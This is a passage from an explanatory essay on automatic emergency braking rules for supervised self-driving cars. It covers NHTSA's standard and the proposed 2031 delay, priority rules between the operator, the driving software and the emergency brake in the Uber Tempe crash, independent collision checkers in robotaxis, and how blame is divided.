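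The two companies asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h (6 mph). NHTSA refused after estimating that this would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death each year. The lost benefits would be $179.1 million, or 4.9% of the total from pedestrian braking.

Allowing a car to hit a pedestrian at 6 mph instead of stopping would have done very little to reduce false braking, because the car could start braking only about 0.02 seconds later at 44 mph and 0.04 seconds later at 25 mph. The software can gather almost no new information about a pedestrian in that time. The allowance would mainly have helped cars pass the test when they almost stopped in time. Carmakers could reasonably want that, but it is a separate argument from reducing false braking.

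The Alliance also submitted a simulation of the test in which a pedestrian walks out from behind an obstruction. A car has to respond within 0.35 seconds to pass, and the Alliance argued that no human driver behind it could react so quickly. But if both cars brake equally hard, the driver behind only needs a gap at least as long as his own response time. Many people follow more closely than that, so there is a real danger of a rear-end collision, but that danger exists whenever a car stops suddenly, including when a good human driver brakes to avoid hitting a child.

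Neither side had numbers on whether the standard would increase false braking. NHTSA called the industry's fears speculative and assumed in its analysis that the rate would stay the same. That assumption favors the agency's case and may be too optimistic, because cars built to avoid contact at higher speeds must commit to braking when objects are farther away. The agency's better argument is its estimate that the benefits would be 17 to 21 times the costs. Extra false braking would have to cancel about 94% of the benefits before the rule stopped paying for itself.

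The Alliance thought it unfair to make carmakers build more sensitive brakes and then order recalls when the brakes proved too sensitive. NHTSA replied that two track tests can't represent every shadow and guardrail, and that investigators can examine what a particular model does on real roads. A developer with a small fleet can do the equivalent by reviewing every automatic stop its cars make.

### The proposed delay to 2031

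The deadline for most carmakers is 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, with small manufacturers following a year later. The proposal is open to comment for 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change. The headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the extension sound settled, and Land Line reported it as settled.

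NHTSA has become less optimistic about the technology. In 2024, it cited rapid progress in an IIHS test in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 43 mph. The share of cars that avoided hitting it on every run had risen from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two years later, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA based this on preliminary tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light; the Tempe crash happened in the dark.

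Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, notes that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking and that carmakers had been given more than five years. But some of those systems would fail the new tests, so the 90% figure doesn't show that carmakers could meet the original date. Most buyers will still get some automatic braking during the delay, though perhaps not the kind that works for a pedestrian at night.

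The industry's court challenge to the standard, which the Alliance filed in January 2025, was still on hold in April 2026, according to National Law Review. In its new proposal, NHTSA asks for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, evidence both sides lacked in 2024.

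## Deciding which command the vehicle obeys

In an ordinary car, an emergency brake can conflict only with the driver. A supervised self-driving car has an operator, an automated driving system and an emergency brake, and any two of the three can issue conflicting commands. At 44 mph, half a second of conflict can use up most of the time in which the car could still stop. The developer therefore has to write a priority rule before the car goes on the road.

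The safety engineer Ladkin (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, says that switching one system off can be reasonable, because engineers who leave two safety systems running have to check every combination of their states for hazards. He calls this a monster task. For example, suppose the operator can be idle, steering, braking or accelerating, Uber's system can be driving normally, suppressing action, braking hard or slowing gently, and Volvo's can be idle, warning, strengthening the driver's braking or braking by itself. That gives 64 combinations, without counting the different orders in which they can occur. But Ladkin adds that the system left running will handle some situations worse than the one switched off, as happened in Tempe. He thinks Uber should have used different radar frequencies instead.

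### Braking while the driving system steers

If Volvo's emergency brake had been active in Tempe, it would probably have conflicted with Uber's system. At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's system planned to steer around Herzberg on the right, and according to the NTSB that plan stayed valid until 1.2 seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulation, the emergency brake acted at 1.4 seconds. For 0.2 seconds, Volvo's system would have been braking while Uber's still had a valid plan to avoid the collision by steering.

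A rule that favoured the driving system whenever it had a path around the obstacle would have blocked the brake for those 0.2 seconds. With brakes that increase deceleration at 20 m/s³, full braking from 1.4 seconds would have stopped the car just short of Herzberg, but from 1.2 seconds the car would have hit her at 16 mph. The steering plan was also poor, because in 1.5 seconds she would walk two to three metres toward the side where the car was going to pass.

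The opposite rule, under which the braking command always takes priority, can prevent a swerve that would have avoided a collision, because braking and turning share the tyres' grip. On the Tempe road, a swerve at 5 m/s² left enough grip to brake at about 0.77 g, but braking at the full 0.92 g left none for turning. If an obstacle appeared one second ahead of a car travelling at 44 mph, the car could swerve clear of it, but would hit it at 13 mph if it braked fully in a straight line.

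Still, braking limits the damage if the software is wrong. If a swerve fails, the vehicle could hit the obstacle at 44 mph. Assuming harm rises with the square of speed, steering is better only if it fails less than about one time in twelve.

A better rule is to have the emergency brake check the planned path. An ordinary emergency brake has no information about the car's next turn, so it may brake for an object that the car would have missed. If the driving system shares its plan, the emergency brake can compare it with its own measurements of the obstacle and intervene only if the car would still hit the obstacle. In Tempe, tracking Herzberg as she walked would have provided good grounds for rejecting the plan to pass on the right.

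### When the operator overrides the brake

Uber's rule in March 2018 was that the operator always won. Even unfastening the seat belt switched the driving system off at once.

If pressing the accelerator cancels emergency braking, the operator can override false braking when a lorry is close behind. According to a recall document published by NHTSA, a test car belonging to Zoox, a robotaxi developer, wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard in San Francisco in April 2024, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. To prevent that collision by accelerating, the safety driver on board would have had to notice the motorcycle and recognise the braking as false almost immediately.

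People also override automation wrongly. In one of the 37 earlier incidents in Uber's records, an operator took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle in the test car's lane and steered into a parked car. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver whose quick reaction to a car ahead contributed to a different collision. Waymo's review concluded that its software would have avoided the collision, but Waymo was judging its own product. We can learn little from these cases about how often overriding works, because successful interventions rarely appear in crash records.

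If automatic braking always overrides the accelerator, it protects people when an operator panics and presses the wrong pedal, but the operator cannot stop it from braking when there is no hazard. A compromise is for the vehicle to ignore a light touch on the accelerator but release the brake after a firm press held for half a second. During that half-second, full braking would slow the car by about 10 mph, enough to surprise a driver following closely but far less dangerous than stopping in the lane.

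Steering needs a different rule, one that gives the operator the steering when they grab the wheel but keeps the emergency brake on. Suppose the emergency brake starts 1.4 seconds before a car at 44 mph would hit an obstacle, and the operator grabs the wheel 0.7 seconds later. If steering switches off all automatic control, as it did in Uber's system, the car is still travelling at 30 mph and nothing is braking it. The Tempe operator also steered before she braked.

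### Two different braking commands

The driving system and the emergency brake can also demand different amounts of braking. Suppose a car at 44 mph is 1.4 seconds from an obstacle. The emergency brake commands 0.92 g, and the driving system commands a gradual slowdown at 2 m/s² (0.20 g):

| Priority rule | If the obstacle is real | If it does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the harder command | Stops 6 m short | Needless emergency stop |
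| Average the two | Hits at 20 mph | Needless braking at 0.56 g |
| Obey the gentler command | Hits at 37 mph | Slight slowing |

Averaging the driver's and the automatic system's braking commands is a poor compromise, because the car brakes hard enough to endanger traffic behind it and still hits the obstacle.

Obeying the harder command prevents more collisions but causes more false braking. If each system brakes falsely once every 10,000 miles, the car will do so about once every 5,000. If each misses one emergency in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. Requiring both systems to agree before the car brakes hard would nearly eliminate false braking, but the car would then fail to brake in 19 emergencies out of a hundred.

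The rule must also specify that when a system sends no command, the brake module treats this as neither an instruction to brake nor an instruction to keep going. A module that treated Uber's action suppression as an instruction to keep going would have blocked Volvo's brake for a full second.

### What Uber and Volvo changed

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency so that they no longer interfered with Volvo's. It also worked with Volvo to set which system has priority when both command emergency braking. The NTSB says the priority depends on the circumstances but does not list them.

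In the nine months between the crash and Uber's return to public roads, the companies solved both problems that had kept Volvo's equipment switched off. This weakens the excuse that the two systems were incompatible, although a delay caused by conflicting commands did less harm at the new limit of 25 mph than it would have at 45 mph.

A rule that depends on circumstances can be sensible, but something has to judge the circumstances correctly. Airbus airliners have long used such a rule. Elish (2019) explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the flight computer normally overrides any pilot action that would stall the aircraft. If the computer loses data it needs, it withdraws this protection and gives the pilots primary control.

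That happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009, after ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. A pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees and would stall at about 10, but the angle reached 41. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

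The stall warning made things worse. At extreme angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. A test car that hands braking to its operator when a sensor fails creates a similar risk, because she becomes fully responsible when the car can give her the least information. Its alarm also should not stop just because the software has lost track of the hazard.

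### Why the second system needs its own perception

A priority rule matters only when the systems issue conflicting commands. If the alarm or emergency brake relies on the driving system's data about the road, the two will usually respond the same way, even when that data is wrong. Uber's software did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so an emergency brake that relied on its predictions would not have been triggered sooner.

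In *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system*, Templeton gives an example of layered protection in which a car misses something every 100 miles and its operator catches 999 of every 1,000 misses, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. He calls this just at the limit of what might be acceptable, because human drivers have a small collision about that often and one reported to the police about every 500,000 miles. He also mentions a rumour that Uber's cars needed an intervention every 13 miles. If each intervention prevented a collision, the same operator would let one through every 13,000 miles, though many interventions are probably precautionary.

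Multiplying the two error rates assumes that the operator's mistakes are unrelated to the car's. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{car misses}) \times P(\text{operator misses}\mid\text{car misses})$$

The last term can be much larger than the operator's usual error rate. Suppose one in twenty of the car's misses involves something that people also find hard to see, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, and that the operator catches only nine in ten of those. Even if she catches 999 in 1,000 of the rest, both she and the car will miss something about every 17,000 miles.

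An emergency brake has the same weakness if it shares the driving system's perception. Return to Templeton's 100,000 miles and add a brake that catches nine in ten of the remaining misses, except for those caused by shared perception, which it never catches:

| Share of remaining misses caused by shared perception | Miles per miss that gets past everything |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 526,000 |
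| 50% | 182,000 |
| All | 100,000 |

With half the misses shared, even a brake that caught all the others would raise the figure to only 200,000 miles. A developer would gain more by making the brake's perception more independent than by improving the brake itself.

Independence can come from separate sensors, separate software or both. In Tempe, separate software would have mattered more, because Uber's sensors had detected Herzberg in time but the software kept discarding her earlier positions. Ladkin notes that the software therefore could not apply a rule to avoid any object on a collision course. A second program could have applied such a rule to the same lidar data without deciding whether she was a vehicle or a bicycle.

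Separate sensors protect against other failures, such as dirt on a lens, but they can also interfere with each other, as Uber and Volvo expected their radars to do.

### Collision checkers in current robotaxis

Some developers now build this second layer into their vehicles. According to Zoox (2026), its main driving software locates the vehicle, perceives its surroundings, predicts what others will do, plans a path and follows it. The second layer uses its own perception and algorithms to check whether the planned path is safe and decide whether to intervene. The Next Web (2026) says it can veto the main system's plan.

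The checker apparently runs its own software but uses the same sensors as the main software. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior Software Engineer*, says that the checker processes raw sensor data, partly with geometric methods that engineers can interpret, and runs in parallel with the main software. This design would be useful in a failure like Uber's, where the sensors worked but the software misinterpreted their data. It would be less useful if something obscured the sensors.

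Smoke may be an example of a hazard that a second layer of checking misses. In July 2026, Zoox recalled 105 robotaxis because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly near active emergency scenes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The recall shows that the second layer did not cover every hazard, but it does not establish that the checker failed, because it concerned the driving software as a whole.

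Little public evidence shows how much Zoox's checker helps. Zoox published its safety framework in August 2026 without giving its fleet's collision rate, as The Next Web points out. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) adds that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions, not an independent certification.

Waymo also describes independent collision-avoidance systems, which monitor the road ahead and behind and can slow or stop the car if the main system does not respond. If they act only when the main system does nothing, they could miss a case like Tempe, where the main system responded with a bad steering plan. A system that can reject the main system's plan avoids that problem but has more opportunities to brake unnecessarily.

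These robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. A test car can use the same kind of checker and also give its operator an alarm. Zoox tests new software in converted cars with human drivers before it allows driverless use.

### Other ways to share control

A developer can avoid some conflicts by changing how the operator and the automation share decisions. Elish cites a ten-level scale of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything without a human. A collision alarm is near the bottom because it only advises.

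A slightly higher level of automation proposes an action and waits for approval. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers approve automatic lane changes by using the turn signal. That works for a lane change, which can usually wait, but in an emergency, waiting for approval would delay braking by the operator's full response time.

The car can instead announce that it is about to brake, then brake unless the operator objects. At 44 mph, it would have to make the announcement 2.6 seconds before impact to give the operator 1.5 seconds to object before the last moment for braking. That is slightly earlier than the Volvo alarm sounded in simulation. Uber's action suppression gave Uber's operator only one second, without any announcement.

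When there is less time, the car has to brake before giving the operator a reason. A short message identifying what triggered the braking would help the operator decide whether to let the car continue.

The person and the automation can also share control continuously, through forces in the steering wheel or pedals. The accelerator might push back harder as the car closes on an obstacle, or the wheel might pull gently toward a clear lane. The person can feel what the automation is doing and either go along with the force or override it. The two control sticks in the Airbus on Flight 447 were not linked by forces like these. One pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew what the other was doing.

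This method is better suited to a person who is already driving than to a test-car operator. An operator who hovers over the controls, as Uber required, feels no force from them. If she rested her hands on the wheel, the car would have to distinguish that contact from an attempt to take over.

### Who is responsible

The priority rule also affects who gets blamed. Uber's rule let the operator overrule the driving system at any moment, which made it easy to hold her responsible when she didn't intervene.

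Prosecutors originally charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Uber faced no criminal charges. KQED's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* reports that the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. That office took the case because of a potential conflict of interest in the county that includes Tempe.

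Because the operator pleaded guilty, no trial tested her defence. Her lawyers said that she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She had told the NTSB, however, that the company phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the car's tablet. Her lawyers also argued that Uber shared the blame because it had removed the second operator.

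Elish offers a broader version of that argument, calling such operators "moral crumple zones". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, these operators absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology, even though they had limited control over it. Early reactions in Tempe fit this pattern. Within days, the police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, but she would not rule out charges against the operator. Press coverage soon concentrated on the operator too.

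Elish finds the same pattern after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Operators there shut off emergency cooling pumps that had started automatically, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the instruments the operators relied on were misleading. Elish acknowledges that operators do not always become scapegoats, and gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. Software in this 1980s radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. The machine indicated to its technicians that it had not delivered the dose, and the blame fell on the manufacturer.

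The Tempe operator had much more control than those technicians. She could see the road and stop the car by pressing the brake. Uber had trained her to look out for jaywalkers and forbidden phone use. The prosecutor, Tiffany Brady, told the court that the operator "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

Green defends the operator on the website Visual Expert and argues that the NTSB contradicted itself. The agency stressed how badly people supervise automation, then named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The objection has some force, since more than a third of the people Victor and colleagues tested without attention alerts also stopped watching for long periods.

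But the operator was playing a television show, which goes well beyond letting her gaze wander. According to streaming records, the show began at 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car entered public roads. Boredom on that trip therefore cannot explain why she started it, although 73 uneventful trips may have convinced her that doing so was safe.

Her guilt does not reduce Uber's responsibility. Uber had already caught other operators breaking its phone rule, so it could foresee that another would look away. It still sent her out alone, with Volvo's automatic braking turned off and an alert that sounded too late to help. In the comments under his article, Templeton faults Uber's software but says the company's bigger mistake was having only one safety driver, and not a good one, without systems to help her or check that she was doing her job.

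An active emergency brake would have made the operator less likely to kill someone by watching television, and Uber controlled whether the brake was active. Watching television would still have been unacceptable. A developer that adds such a brake also has to tell operators which hazards it can miss, because an operator who has heard only that the car will stop for pedestrians has some excuse for waiting for it to brake.

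Responsibility for a crash should follow the priority rule. If the automatic brake activates when it shouldn't and the operator can't cancel it, the developer is responsible for the resulting crash. If she can cancel automatic braking and wrongly does so, she bears part of the blame, and so does the developer if the design made that mistake easy.

Dividing blame this way requires a record of which command reached the brakes, and when. The Tempe car had only two controllers, but because of a slight communication delay, the NTSB could not tell whether Uber's gradual slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.
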